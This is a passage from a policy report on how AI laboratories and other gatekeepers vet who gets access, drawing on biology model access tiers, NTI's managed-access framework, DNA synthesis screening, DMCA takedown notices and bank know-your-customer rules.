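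Anthropic describes no arrest or lawsuit in either report, but that doesn't show whether any referral led to a prosecution. Anthropic may have chosen to leave such outcomes out, and the authorities don't always tell a company what they did with its information.

At least one AI provider has sued over resold access. In December 2024, Microsoft filed a case against a group it accused of using customers' stolen keys to reach its OpenAI service and selling that access to others. It later named defendants in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft relied on laws against computer misuse and racketeering, among others. Because the case was about stolen keys, a win for Microsoft would not establish whether a laboratory can recover damages for a false answer on an application, or how a court would measure them.

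It is also hard to tell how often approved users misuse their access. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Claude Fable or Mythos, and only one of its misuse cases, which involved copying a model's abilities, involved either model family. This is encouraging, since Anthropic reserves Mythos for vetted users. But Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable, and it gives no rate of misuse among verified users. Calculating one would require the number of approved users, the number caught, and an estimate of how many the monitoring misses.

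The detection rate matters most when a laboratory has caught nobody. For example, if monitoring has a 30% chance of catching each dishonest user, a laboratory that has approved three such users has about a one in three chance (0.7³) of catching none of them. With eight, the chance is about 6%. A clean record would therefore be good evidence that there aren't dozens of dishonest users but weak evidence that there aren't two or three, who could still do a lot of damage. A laboratory could estimate its detection rate by having trusted testers misuse approved accounts in agreed ways, without warning the monitoring staff, and counting how many testers the staff catch.

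## Biology models and institutions that vouch for their researchers

An employer usually knows far more than an AI laboratory about the people who use its account. A university can find out which of its virologists has a grant to study influenza and which resigned last week. OpenAI therefore opens its biology programmes to organisations, which promise to supervise their own researchers. This is institutional vouching, in which an organisation confirms that a researcher is genuine and has a legitimate project, and loses something if it is wrong.

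Even a well-supervised biologist doesn't need every answer a model could give. In SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, 15 experts wrote 542 test prompts and judged that a model should answer 144 for anyone, 149 only for verified researchers, and 249 for no one. By that standard, a biology tier would unlock just over a third of the prompts a model should refuse to answer for the public, though the share depends on which prompts the experts chose to write.

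### OpenAI's biology addendum

OpenAI offers Trusted Access for Biology Research to organisations that want to use its general models for biology. These organisations give the same warranty of accuracy as cybersecurity customers, and also make detailed promises about how they manage their staff.

They may use the programme only for "institutionally authorized" research that they described in their approved application. This makes the purpose of the research easier to check, since a university can look up whether a doctoral student's project has approval. The check is less useful at a small company where the director who wants the research also authorises it.

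The addendum lists misconduct policies and reporting channels, such as a way to raise concerns anonymously. It also lists controls on insider risk, the danger that someone with legitimate access will misuse it. OpenAI's examples include regular reviews of who has access, background checks where appropriate, and splitting up sensitive duties so that the same person doesn't both grant access and review its use.

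A named person has to oversee access and respond to insider threats. OpenAI then knows whom to contact, and people at a large university can't all assume that someone else is keeping watch. But the contract binds the organisation, so that person probably wouldn't be personally liable for a failure.

The organisation must also tell OpenAI within 24 hours about any suspected or actual misuse, unauthorised access or breach of the terms. Universities can take weeks to investigate a complaint, so they would have to report a researcher before they knew whether he had done anything wrong.

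OpenAI can check some of these promises beforehand by reading the misconduct policy or interviewing the named person. It will be much harder to find out whether junior scientists trust the reporting channel enough to use it. OpenAI can demand more documents at any time, but the addendum doesn't mention inspections.

The indemnity resembles the one in the cybersecurity addendum, but the biology version has no sentence removing the limits on the customer's liability. If a university's main agreement caps its liability at a year's fees, the cap probably still applies when OpenAI sues over a false answer. It is less clear whether the cap limits the indemnity, which applies "notwithstanding anything to the contrary in the Agreement". OpenAI could argue that those words override the cap.

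OpenAI exempts government bodies that can't legally agree to the indemnity, as it does in cybersecurity. Many American state universities face such restrictions, so a state university with billions of dollars in assets may owe OpenAI nothing under this clause.

### Research and Discovery

Organisations that want OpenAI's most capable biology models must apply separately for GPT-Rosalind. OpenAI opened that programme to eligible organisations worldwide on 11 September, according to an update to its *Introducing GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026).

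OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two tiers. Rosalind Discovery is for everyday work such as reviewing literature, analysing data and planning experiments, and uses the older Rosalind 5.5 model. Rosalind Research is for frontier biology and includes GPT-6 Rosalind Research, which only a limited set of organisations can use. Discovery customers need a further review to move to the Research tier.

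Discovery has the weaker model but stricter monitoring. OpenAI presumably trusts Research customers more, and strict monitoring of scientists who work on dangerous viruses every day would set off a lot of false alarms. But a dishonest scientist at a Research organisation gets both a stronger model and less scrutiny.

According to the *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI did not use automated monitors to block the model's unsafe answers in real time, unlike with its flagship models. The model still refused malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon, and OpenAI monitored for misuse afterwards. Later monitoring can end a scientist's access, but the scientist will still know what they have already read. OpenAI has since added separate safeguards for Discovery, and the *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), published on 30 October, still lists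 trust-based access among the safeguards.

During the research preview, applicants certified their answers on OpenAI's *Request access* form in much the same words as cybersecurity applicants, then showed a government ID. The ID identified the person who submitted the form, but not the scientists who would use the model. The organisation was supposed to know who they were. Today, someone authorised to represent the organisation applies, and a verified owner or administrator of its account must accept the terms before anyone gets access.

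University labs can take a different route. In October, OpenAI's *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* introduced sponsored access for eligible labs. If a US university has no Enterprise agreement with OpenAI, the principal investigator (the scientist who runs the lab) or another designated lead applies and then manages the lab's access. Labs at universities with an agreement go through the university's administrators. Approval for one lab doesn't extend to other labs that share the university's email domain.

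A principal investigator knows her lab's members better than any central office does. But she also wants access to the model and depends on them to finish her papers, which makes her a poor judge of whether one of them is a risk. A university could also ask its biosafety officer to approve the application.

Smaller companies and nonprofits that work on defences such as disease surveillance can apply to OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* for free API access to the model. The application includes sections on biosecurity and access controls.

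### NTI's ladder of checks

Most biological AI tools come from developers with much less money than OpenAI, including many university groups. In January, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, published *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), which advises these developers on which users to give access to. The checks it recommends depend on how dangerous the tool is and on whether users can download the model or only query it through an API. A host can monitor an API, but anyone who downloads the model can remove its safeguards and pass it on.

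| Risk level | Example of a tool | Who may download it | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | A general model of proteins or genomes that nobody has validated in experiments | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs versions of a common gene-therapy virus that evade existing immunity | The same, with a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
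| 4, high | Trained on genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new experimental data | The same, with a specific project that needs it | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use it |

Carter and Butchello would assign a higher level to a tool if its developers had generated new experimental data, if it could produce designs unlike anything in nature, or if it worked across many organisms.

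A user counts as identifiable and legitimate if she passes an automated check of her email address or phone number and shows an affiliation with a relevant institution or group. If she must also have a reason for access, the developer confirms her identity with a call or a government ID and looks for signs that she belongs to the scientific community, such as publications. If she must have a specific project, the developer examines evidence such as grant documents, or asks someone else at her institution who knows the plans.

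A grant is fairly good evidence of a scientist's purpose. Somebody outside the lab has read the proposal and funded the work, and usually gains nothing from the scientist's access to a model. A colleague's word is weaker evidence, because the colleague may be a friend or a co-author.

For tools at levels 3 and 4, Carter and Butchello suggest that developers might ask for a signature instead of a click before anyone downloads a model. Judging by the experiments on honesty oaths, a signature probably won't prevent many lies, though it could help prove who accepted the terms. Carter and Butchello also suggest keeping the model on protected servers, so that people who signed in bad faith couldn't download it.

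The framework draws on six case studies of organisations that had restricted access to biological data or tools, or were considering it. The smaller organisations complained about the cost of hosting and lawyers. One foundation had mostly shared its data with people it already knew, so it had not needed a formal way to verify strangers. Several organisations had judged the risks of their own tools case by case, with little guidance.

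Two US national laboratories had found ways to rely less on users' promises. One planned to let outsiders use its most sensitive systems, which combine AI with laboratory experiments, only on site and under direct supervision. The other had built an epidemic model with detailed data on the US population. When a government agency wants a forecast, the laboratory runs the model itself and briefs the agency on the results, so no outside user has to attest to anything. This process is slow, and it has made the work hard to publish because most journals want authors to release their models.

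Identity checks can also deter honest people. One interviewee told Carter and Butchello that some scientists might not want to identify themselves because they fear their research interests would make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation. Other interviewees doubted that foreign researchers would readily join a platform run by the US government.

### Know Your Scientist

Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know Your Scientist*, would make the institution responsible for most of the vetting. They argue that software can't yet reliably identify dangerous newly designed proteins, so companies that host biological models should instead decide whether to trust the user. Their three-layer scheme borrows from banks' customer checks.

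In the first layer, a researcher applies to her own institution, which vouches for her by confirming her identity, role and purpose and checking that she isn't on a government exclusion list, such as the US sanctions list. The host decides which institutions to trust and sets stricter requirements for riskier models. For instance, it might accept only institutions with a biosafety committee, a panel that reviews potentially hazardous experiments.

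The next safeguard is output screening, in which software compares each sequence the model generates with known pathogens and hazardous functions. If it finds a match that the researcher's stated purpose doesn't explain, the host can freeze the result while a person reviews it. The reviewer would let someone developing an influenza vaccine continue, because that work naturally produces sequences that resemble viral proteins. The reviewer would look more closely if the same sequences came from someone who said he was studying mitochondria, the parts of a cell that produce energy.

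The last layer is behaviour monitoring over weeks or months. One flagged sequence may mean little, so the host tracks repeated flags, odd login patterns and work that has drifted from the stated purpose. Once these signals pass a threshold, a person decides whether to suspend access.

Reviewers compare everything else with the stated purpose, so a dishonest researcher would lie about it, for example by saying that he was developing influenza vaccines. Software might never detect the lie, but his department would probably know that he had never worked on such vaccines. Vouching and monitoring are therefore useful together, because the host sees what he does with the model and the institution knows what he is supposed to be doing.

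The main penalty is losing access. Feldman and colleagues would also let hosts cut off an entire institution if it repeatedly vouched for people who caused problems, and they want hosts to share their exclusion lists so that a banned user can't move to a competitor. Sharing the lists would make a ban much more serious, including for someone banned by mistake. Feldman and colleagues leave appeals for each host to work out.

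They also acknowledge that a government could set up a front institution, and that the scheme can't restrict open-weight models, which people download and run themselves. SecureBio tested 52 models and found that every open-weight model refused fewer than half of the dangerous prompts. It estimated that open-weight models were only about four months behind closed ones in capability. Because a liar could use an open-weight model instead, he gains less from getting into a biology tier, and keeping him out protects the public less.

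### What DNA companies ask their customers

DNA synthesis companies, which make DNA to match the genetic sequences customers send them, have more practice than AI laboratories at vetting customers. Companies that screen their orders check both the sequence and the buyer. Carter and Butchello report that good practice for a harmless sequence includes confirming the customer's institutional affiliation. If the sequence resembles part of a pathogen or toxin, companies look into the customer's scientific background and project. They often also ask for documents showing that the institution is legitimate and for a signed approval from its biosafety officer.

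These checks are stricter than any in NTI's framework, even those for the most dangerous AI tools. They are also easier to carry out, because the company knows which sequence it is making and where it is sending the parcel, while an AI developer sees a series of questions and has to guess what the scientist will do with the answers. A biosafety officer's signature is useful too, because the officer can inspect the scientist's lab and usually has less to gain from the order than the scientist does.

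Governments have mostly encouraged this screening without requiring it. In 2023, the US health department recommended that companies verify their customers' identities and follow up on orders for worrying sequences to confirm that the buyer had a legitimate use for them. A 2024 White House framework added a financial incentive, under which federally funded scientists were to buy only from companies that attested to following it. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. Feldman and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that the administration's policy discussions included proposals for broader screening and stronger enforcement. Britain's voluntary guidance, issued in October 2024, asked companies to screen both orders and customers.

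The 2024 framework had the same weakness as an access form, because the government relied on companies to be truthful about whether they were screening orders. Test purchases have shown that some companies ship orders they should have questioned.

A customer turned away by one company can try another, or split a dangerous sequence among several companies so that none of them sees all of it. Companies could make this harder by warning each other, but they have good reasons to hesitate. Sharing details of an order could reveal a client's unpublished research. Telling competitors that a named person is suspicious could breach privacy law or lead to a defamation claim. If several companies then refuse to serve him, they may also worry about competition law. The suspicion may also be wrong, since often all a company knows is that the customer stopped answering its questions, perhaps because he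 found a cheaper supplier.

American banks have some legal protection when they share suspicions about money laundering with each other. AI laboratories would probably want similar protection before joining the shared exclusion list that Feldman and colleagues propose. A list limited to people whose identity a laboratory had verified and whose misuse it had documented would reduce the legal risk but leave out most suspicions.

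### When vouching works

A university can't easily disappear and reapply under another name, and it has a lot to lose. Suppose access is worth $10,000 a year to each of a university's 300 approved scientists. Losing it for a year would cost the university $3 million, and OpenAI could impose that loss without going to court. That gives the university good reason to turn down a researcher it has doubts about.

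But the same threat could give the university a reason to hide misuse. Suppose that reporting an incident carries a 20% chance that OpenAI will cut off the whole university. Reporting then costs the university $600,000 on average. If OpenAI would discover only 10% of unreported incidents, and would cut off the university whenever it discovered one, not reporting costs $300,000 on average, so the university does better by breaking the 24-hour rule.

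OpenAI could fix this by keeping a university's chance of losing access after promptly reporting an incident below 10%, the chance that OpenAI would discover the incident itself. For example, it could promise to suspend only the researcher involved if the university reports the incident in time. It could still cut off universities that it catches hiding incidents.

Institutions can also overlook warning signs in people they have employed for decades. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's main biodefence laboratory, sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He died before prosecutors could charge him, and some scientists have questioned the evidence. A panel of experts later reviewed his psychiatric records and found that his history should have disqualified him from a security clearance, and that officials could have discovered it by following up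 on the information available to them. Ivins would have passed NTI's checks, since he had publications, a government employer and real vaccine projects.

Oversight can also be weaker than it looks. A biosafety committee mainly reviews laboratory experiments, and its members may never ask what a scientist types into an AI model. A start-up can appoint a committee of its founders' friends. The host sees only the approvals, so it can't easily tell which institutions are careful. The host could ask each institution how many requests it has refused. If one has vouched for 400 people and refused nobody, the host should probably ask how it checks them, although its staff may be excellent.

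Scientists without an institution start at a disadvantage. Carter and Butchello warn that measures of legitimacy tend to favour established, wealthy institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. Several interviewees wanted flexible criteria, and one wanted a person rather than an automated check to judge each case.

Feldman and colleagues would let an institution sponsor an independent researcher. The sponsor would vet her and her project, and risk its own standing if she misused the model. They would also treat an institution's refusal to sponsor someone as a sign of risk. That seems unfair, since a university gains little from sponsoring a stranger and could lose access for its own staff, so it will turn away many harmless people. Under NTI's framework, an independent researcher might at least be able to use a medium-risk tool through an API. She could point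 to her membership of a relevant scientific group, and the host could monitor her requests.

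## Copyright takedown notices made under penalty of perjury

AI access forms are too new for anyone to know how often applicants lie on them, but American copyright law has a longer record. Since 1998, it has let people ask an online company to remove copies of their work by sending a notice, part of which they make under penalty of perjury. The company usually acts without asking for proof. TorrentFreak's *A DMCA “Bot War”* reports that Google Search alone processed more than five billion removal requests in 2025.

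### What the sender swears to

Section 512 of the US Copyright Act, which Congress added through the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), sets the rules for takedown notices. Courts can award up to $150,000 for each infringed work, so a website full of users' uploads could face ruinous claims. Section 512 protects the website from these claims if, among other things, it promptly removes material after receiving a valid notice.

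The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17* lists what a notice must contain. The sender signs it, gives contact details, identifies the copyrighted work and says where to find the copy. The sender also states a good-faith belief that nobody authorised the use, that the notice is accurate and, under penalty of perjury, that the sender may act for the copyright owner. The penalty of perjury covers only the claim of authority, not the accusation.

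Suppose a blogger describes a flaw in a firewall and quotes two sentences from the manual. The manufacturer's embarrassed marketing director sends a notice calling the post an infringement. He represents the copyright owner, so he hasn't committed perjury, even if he knows the law allows such a short quotation. If a rival blogger sent the same notice while posing as the manufacturer's lawyer, he would be lying about his authority, and that could be perjury.

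Pike can send a counter-notice, but she must swear to more than her accuser did. She declares under penalty of perjury that she believes the removal was a mistake, gives her name and address, and accepts the jurisdiction of a US federal court. The website then restores the post after 10 to 14 business days, unless the manufacturer sues her first.

A separate provision, section 512(f), does cover the accusation. Anyone who knowingly makes a false and material claim of infringement is liable for the resulting damages and legal fees of the user and the website. The marketing director could therefore be sued, but not prosecuted under the perjury clause.

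### How often notices are wrong

*Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) examined six months of notices from Lumen, a public archive. The notices were from 2013 and contained more than 108 million removal requests. The researchers and a team of law students read a random sample of 1,826 requests and compared the work each sender named with the material the sender wanted removed. Nearly all the requests concerned Google's web search, and most came from companies that search for copies and send notices automatically.

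In 4.2% of requests, the material plainly wasn't the work in question. One sender protecting the musician Usher's songs targeted a film called *The House of Usher*. Altogether, 28.4% of requests raised questions about their validity, for example because the sender hadn't clearly identified the work or because the copying might have been fair use, which the law permits. Some of these requests may have been justified. But Urban and colleagues also gave senders the benefit of the doubt in the 26% of cases where they couldn't examine the material.

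Only a handful of requests had problems with the formal statements, including the one made under penalty of perjury. Google's online form requires these statements, so senders almost always supplied them, even when they were careless about the rest of the request.

A second sample, of 1,732 requests to Google's image search, came mostly from individuals and small businesses, and 70.2% were questionable. One woman had sent more than half of them, mostly to remove posts she considered defamatory or threatening, but copyright law doesn't cover defamation or threats. Without her requests, 36.8% were still questionable.

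These figures measure errors, most of which were probably not lies, so they are better evidence that a compulsory statement doesn't make people careful than that it doesn't make them honest. They also come almost entirely from one company, and a critic on a University of Akron blog objected that Urban and colleagues had based recommendations for the whole system on such narrow data. Google helped fund the work but didn't direct it.

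Automation makes carelessness easier because software can attach the same statement to a million notices without anyone reading it. Automattic's *Transparency Report Update* (2026) describes AI-generated notices about material that didn't exist on the company's WordPress services. In the second half of 2025, its staff processed 838 unusable reports from the monitoring firm Enforcity, which kept sending them after Automattic repeatedly explained the problem. Automattic suspects that such firms earn money for each report, valid or not. A laboratory could face a similar problem if applicants let AI agents fill in its forms, which is a reason to have a named person confirm the answers.

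### YouTube's open and restricted forms

YouTube publishes data that come closer to measuring lying. Its reviewers separate invalid requests, which are often mistakes, from abuse, which they define as a likely false claim of copyright ownership. Someone who falsely claims to own a video, or to represent its owner, is lying about roughly what the perjury clause covers.

| Tool for requesting removal | Who can use it | Requests judged abusive, July to December 2023 | Removals the uploader contested |
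|---|---|---|---|
| Public web form | Anyone | 6.17% | 7.5% |
| Copyright Match Tool | Members of YouTube's partner programme and people who have already made a valid request | 0.96% | 1.8% |
| Enterprise Webform | Experienced rightsholders and a few anti-piracy companies | 0.00% | 1.5% |

TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025* reports that reviewers still judged that more than 6% of requests made through the public form were abusive, over ten times the rate across the other removal tools. Uploaders contested about 267,000 of the removals requested through the form, or 9.9%. That implies roughly 2.7 million removals, and probably more than 150,000 abusive requests, in a year.

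These figures show that plenty of people ignore the perjury warning. The true rate could be higher, since YouTube counts only the false claims its reviewers recognise. We can't tell from the figures whether the warning deters anyone, because nobody knows how many people would lie without it.

The restricted tools also send legal removal requests, so the perjury clause can't explain why people abuse them so much less. YouTube gives access to people with a record or an evident need, and they could lose a useful tool if they misbehave. Selection probably explains much of the difference, because a record label has less reason than an anonymous troublemaker to invent a claim. Selection of this kind would be good enough for an AI laboratory. YouTube's rule that one valid request opens the Match Tool is also an easy way to build up a record, although a liar could make one honest request first.

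The 6% figure suggests that an open application form could attract more dishonest applicants than the 1% assumed in the earlier example. At 6%, the check in that example would leave one dishonest person among every 150 approved users, instead of one in 940. But YouTube counts requests, not people, and one person can send hundreds, so the share of senders who lie may be smaller.

### Why an honest belief is enough

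Most people who send a bad notice can say they believed it was accurate. In *Rossi v. Motion Picture Association of America* (2004), the film industry's trade association complained about a website that advertised full-length films to download. Nobody at the association had tried to download one, and the site's owner, Michael Rossi, said there were none. The federal appeals court that covers California held that "good faith" required only an honest belief. The association didn't have to investigate, and an unreasonable mistake wouldn't make it liable.

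Two months earlier, a lower court had applied a stricter test to Diebold, a voting machine maker that had sent takedown notices over leaked emails about flaws in its products. The test depended partly on what Diebold should have known if it had taken reasonable care. Diebold lost and paid $125,000, but *Rossi* made similar claims harder to win.

In *Lenz v. Universal Music* (2016), the same appeals court considered a 29-second video of a toddler dancing to a Prince song. Universal had asked YouTube to remove it in 2007, and the child's mother, Stephanie Lenz, sued under section 512(f). The court held that copyright owners must consider fair use before they send a notice. But an owner who has considered it only needs to honestly believe that the use isn't fair, even if a judge would disagree. Lenz and Universal settled in 2018, 11 years after the notice.

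Loren (2011) argued that section 512(f) could protect both copyright owners and lawful users if courts interpreted it appropriately. Under the test courts adopted, someone who sends a takedown notice without checking anything may be safer than someone who checks and ignores the result, unless a court finds that the person who didn't check was deliberately avoiding the truth.

The platforms that Urban and colleagues interviewed rarely thought it worthwhile to sue over false notices under section 512(f). A lawsuit would be slow and expensive, and they could recover only losses they could prove. Urban and colleagues recommended making senders also declare under penalty of perjury that they believe the accusation. They also wanted section 512(f) to cover reckless claims and to offer limited fixed damages, so that victims wouldn't have to prove every loss.

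OpenAI's contract avoids part of this problem, because its warranty doesn't depend on what the customer believed and the signatory must confirm that they made proper inquiries. If the association in *Rossi* had signed a statement like that, Rossi's lawyers could have asked what inquiries it had made. Laboratories that want careful answers should ask applicants what they checked as well as what they believe.

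### When the platform sues

Some platforms have sued anyway. Automattic joined a student journalist, Oliver Hotham, in suing a group called Straight Pride UK, which had used a copyright notice to get one of his articles taken down. The group didn't defend the case. According to the law firm Finnegan, the court awarded $960 for Hotham's lost time, $1,860 for the time of Automattic's staff and $22,264 for legal fees. Without the rule on legal fees, Automattic would have spent far more than it could have recovered.

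In 2019 YouTube sued Christopher Brady of Nebraska under section 512(f) for sending false notices against people who made videos about the game Minecraft, then demanding money to withdraw them. The threat was serious because YouTube closes channels that collect three copyright strikes. YouTube had traced the accounts behind the notices to Brady, and within months of the lawsuit he agreed to pay $25,000, apologise publicly and send no more false notices.

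Google's later case was much larger but achieved less. Bloomberg Law's *Google Sues Group Over Fraudulent Copyright Takedown Requests* (2023) describes Google's complaint against two men in Vietnam, Nguyen Van Duc and Pham Van Thien. Google said the men had used 65 accounts to target more than 117,000 web addresses and had claimed to represent companies including Amazon. They were apparently trying to remove rival T-shirt sellers from search results.

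TorrentFreak's *Google Requests Default Judgment Against DMCA Scammers* reported that the men never responded and that Google asked for no money when it sought judgment. In *Google LLC v. Nguyen et al* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California granted a default judgment, which a court can give when a defendant doesn't appear. Techdirt's *Vietnamese Duo Hit With Injunction After 117,000 Bogus DMCA Claims* (2024) still described section 512(f) as having "no real teeth". An injunction from California is hard to enforce in Vietnam, so Google's ability to close accounts probably protects the T-shirt sellers better.

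Default judgments also make section 512(f) look easier to use than it is, because the defendant isn't there to argue that they honestly believed the notice was accurate. *Rossi* and *Lenz* are better guides to what happens when the defendant has a lawyer.

Even so, Google could compare notices from all 65 accounts and find that the same people were behind them. A single victim, such as a T-shirt seller whose page vanished from the search results, might have seen only one plausible notice from Amazon. An AI laboratory could similarly compare applications to detect one person applying under several names, or ten applicants submitting the same reference letter.

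None of these lawsuits was a perjury prosecution, although the claim to represent Amazon was the sort of lie the clause covers. Prosecutors have used other charges to punish false copyright claims. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processes 4 Million Content ID Claims Per Day, Transparency Report Reveals* mentions two men whom the US Justice Department indicted in 2021 for collecting millions in advertising revenue by falsely claiming rights on YouTube. The charges included wire fraud, and both men later pleaded guilty and went to prison. They had used Content ID, an automated matching system that YouTube offers to rightsholders by contract, so the case didn't depend on a sworn declaration. The case was also simpler than one about model access would be, because the men had taken money.

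People abroad can also lie in sworn counter-notices. One copyright owner told Urban and colleagues that it had received only seven counter-notices in two years. Two resulted from its own mistakes, and the other five came from Russian or Ukrainian file-sharing sites, whose operators knew that it wouldn't sue them there.

### Lies without a visible victim

A false takedown notice usually harms someone immediately. The uploader sees that a video is gone, knows whether the accusation is true, and has a reason to complain. These complaints give the platform evidence it doesn't have to gather itself, although many uploaders are too frightened or too poorly informed to send a counter-notice.

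A false application for an access tier may harm nobody for months. If a consultant invents a client to get a stronger model, no client exists to complain. If he later uses the model to break into a dental practice, its staff will know about the break-in but probably not about the model or the false application. A laboratory therefore can't rely on complaints to find false applications, and a lack of complaints is weak evidence that applicants told the truth.

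The laboratory can sometimes find someone who would object to a false claim. If an applicant claims to work for a hospital, the laboratory can notify the hospital through an address it found independently. A hospital that has never heard of the applicant will probably say so, much as Amazon could have denied sending the T-shirt notices. Like any role check, this won't expose a front company or a dishonest purpose.

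AI laboratories have an advantage over websites because they can check an applicant's answers before granting access. Websites risk losing their legal protection if they delay a removal, and four of the services that Urban and colleagues interviewed complied with every takedown request they received. No comparable law makes a laboratory act quickly on an application.

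## Customer checks at banks and company registers

Copyright law encourages websites to act on a claim without checking it, but know-your-customer (KYC) rules require banks to identify their customers and understand their business. Regulators punish banks that fail to do so. A bank is easier to punish than a money launderer, who may be abroad, penniless or using a false name, because the bank has a known address and a lot of money to lose.

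### From opening an account to reporting a suspicion

If Joan Pike's penetration-testing firm applies for an account, the bank first asks for its registered name and address, proof that the firm exists, and the director's photo ID.

The bank then looks for the beneficial owner, the real person who owns or controls the company. The people named on the paperwork may be nominees, who lend their names to somebody else. Many countries treat anyone who holds at least about a quarter of the shares, directly or through other companies, as a beneficial owner. Suppose an investor owns half of a holding company that owns 60% of Pike's firm. His indirect share is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%, so the bank has to identify him too.

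Next, the bank gives the firm a risk rating based on its country, industry, ownership and expected payments. A firm rated high-risk may have to explain where its money came from and wait for a senior manager's approval. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets the international standards, calls this a risk-based approach.

The bank keeps monitoring the account for as long as it is open. If Pike's firm said it expected £50,000 a month from British clients, and £900,000 arrives from a jeweller abroad, software should raise an alert and an analyst should ask for an invoice.

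If there is no innocent explanation, the bank sends a suspicious-activity report to an authority, which in the United States is the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury. The bank needs only a suspicion, it generally must not tell the customer, and American law protects it from being sued over the report. American financial institutions filed about 4.6 million of these reports in the 2023 fiscal year. They also report cash transactions above $10,000, whether or not they are suspicious.

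The law also punishes customers who lie. In the United States, knowingly making a false statement to an insured bank to influence its decision on an application is a federal crime with a maximum sentence of 30 years. The statement needn't be under oath, and the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Wells* (1997) that it needn't be material either. Congress can therefore make it a crime to lie on an unsworn form that a private company collects, though it has not done so for AI laboratories.

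### The penalties for TD Bank

In October 2024, TD Bank, the tenth largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money and to failing to maintain a proper anti-money-laundering programme. According to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024), the bank left 92% of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, unmonitored between January 2018 and April 2024. Senior executives had insisted on a flat budget while profits and risks grew.

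Three money-laundering networks moved more than $670 million through TD accounts. The largest processed more than $470 million through large cash deposits into nominees' accounts. It gave TD employees gift cards worth more than $57,000, or about 12 cents for every $1,000 laundered. According to FinCEN, one launderer, Da Ying Sze, often carried the cash into branches in bags. TD failed to name him in more than 500 of its reports on large cash transactions. The bank also let more than $5 billion pass through some accounts after deciding to close them.

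Most of these failures happened after customers had opened their accounts. Perfect passport checks would have done little to stop a man from bringing a bag of cash to a cashier who had accepted a gift card.

| Authority | Penalty | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | $1.89 billion | Independent monitor for three years |
| FinCEN | $1.3 billion | Independent monitor for four years |
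| Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a bank regulator | $450 million | Limit on the bank's growth |
| Federal Reserve | $123.5 million | |

JURIST's *TD Bank pleads guilty to violating anti-money laundering law* (2024) lists the two smaller fines, and PYMNTS's *Regulators Tell TD Bank How to Fix AML Failures* describes the limit on the bank's growth. Some payments counted towards more than one penalty, so the total was a little over $3 billion.

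FinCEN had already fined TD $37.5 million in 2013 for failing to report nearly $1 billion in suspicious transactions linked to a Florida Ponzi scheme. The failures in the later case began in January 2014, so the bank seems to have learned very little from the fine. Its executives may have judged that neglecting the checks was cheaper than maintaining them. BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. remediation efforts remain a priority for TD Bank* (2026) reported that TD spent $561 million on repairing its American checks in 2026, about fifteen times the 2013 fine. Repairs cost more than ordinary upkeep, but a bank that expected only another fine of that size could have saved money by doing nothing.

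The larger penalty, the monitors and the limit on growth have at least made TD spend money, and it expects to spend another $350 million to $400 million next year. *Ex-TD Bank employees sentenced in money-laundering scheme* (Ni, 2026) also reported prison sentences for two former mid-level employees. The executives who set the budget were more senior than these employees, and shareholders bear most of the cost of a fine on the bank.

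Penalties on the institutions that check customers also harm honest customers. Suppose an account would earn a bank £300 a year, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to a £5 million fine. The expected fine is £500, so the bank is better off refusing the account, even though it would almost certainly cause no trouble. Charities that work in war zones and small money-transfer firms have complained for years that banks close their accounts for this reason. An AI laboratory facing similar fines would probably drop Pike's twelve-person firm long before it dropped a large bank.

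### What happened when researchers asked for shell companies

A shell company has no real business, but it can hold a bank account. Most shell companies are legal, though criminals like them because investigators who trace money to one may be unable to find the person behind it. International rules therefore require authorities to be able to identify the owner. In practice, this relies on ID checks by the firms that set up companies.

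Findley, Nielson and Sharman, in *Global Shell Games*, tested whether those firms ask for identification. Posing as consultants, they sent 7,466 requests to 3,773 firms in 182 countries. Of the firms that replied, 48% did not ask for a certified copy of a photo ID, and 22% asked for no identity documents at all.

Many firms never replied, which might have been a way of turning away suspicious customers. To check, Findley and colleagues sent these firms a harmless message asking whether they were still in business. More than 90% didn't answer that either, so most had probably not been screening anyone.

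Some requests mentioned the rule on identification, and others added a warning about penalties. The international version of the warning mentioned FATF, and the American version mentioned the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority. The percentages below are shares of all requests, including those that got no reply.

| What the request mentioned | Offered a company without ID | Did not reply |
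|---|---|---|
| International: neither rule nor penalty | 8.7% | 44.9% |
| International: the rule | 9.0% | 48.6% |
| International: penalties and FATF | 7.6% | 49.6% |
| United States: neither rule nor penalty | 11.1% | 72.6% |
| United States: the rule | 9.8% | 76.0% |
| United States: enforcement by the IRS | 7.6% | 79.9% |

Neither reminding firms of the rule nor warning them about FATF had a significant effect on offers without ID, but the IRS warning significantly reduced them. This fits the research on certainty, since an American firm has good reason to think the IRS might catch it, whereas FATF sets standards for governments and doesn't inspect firms.

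Even the IRS warning doesn't seem to have made firms check more carefully. The share of American firms asking for any ID was 1.9% without the warning and 2.5% with it, and more firms stopped replying when they were warned. A threat can apparently make gatekeepers avoid customers instead of checking them. That may be good enough for an AI laboratory worried only about dangerous users, but it doesn't help an honest applicant with an unusual background.

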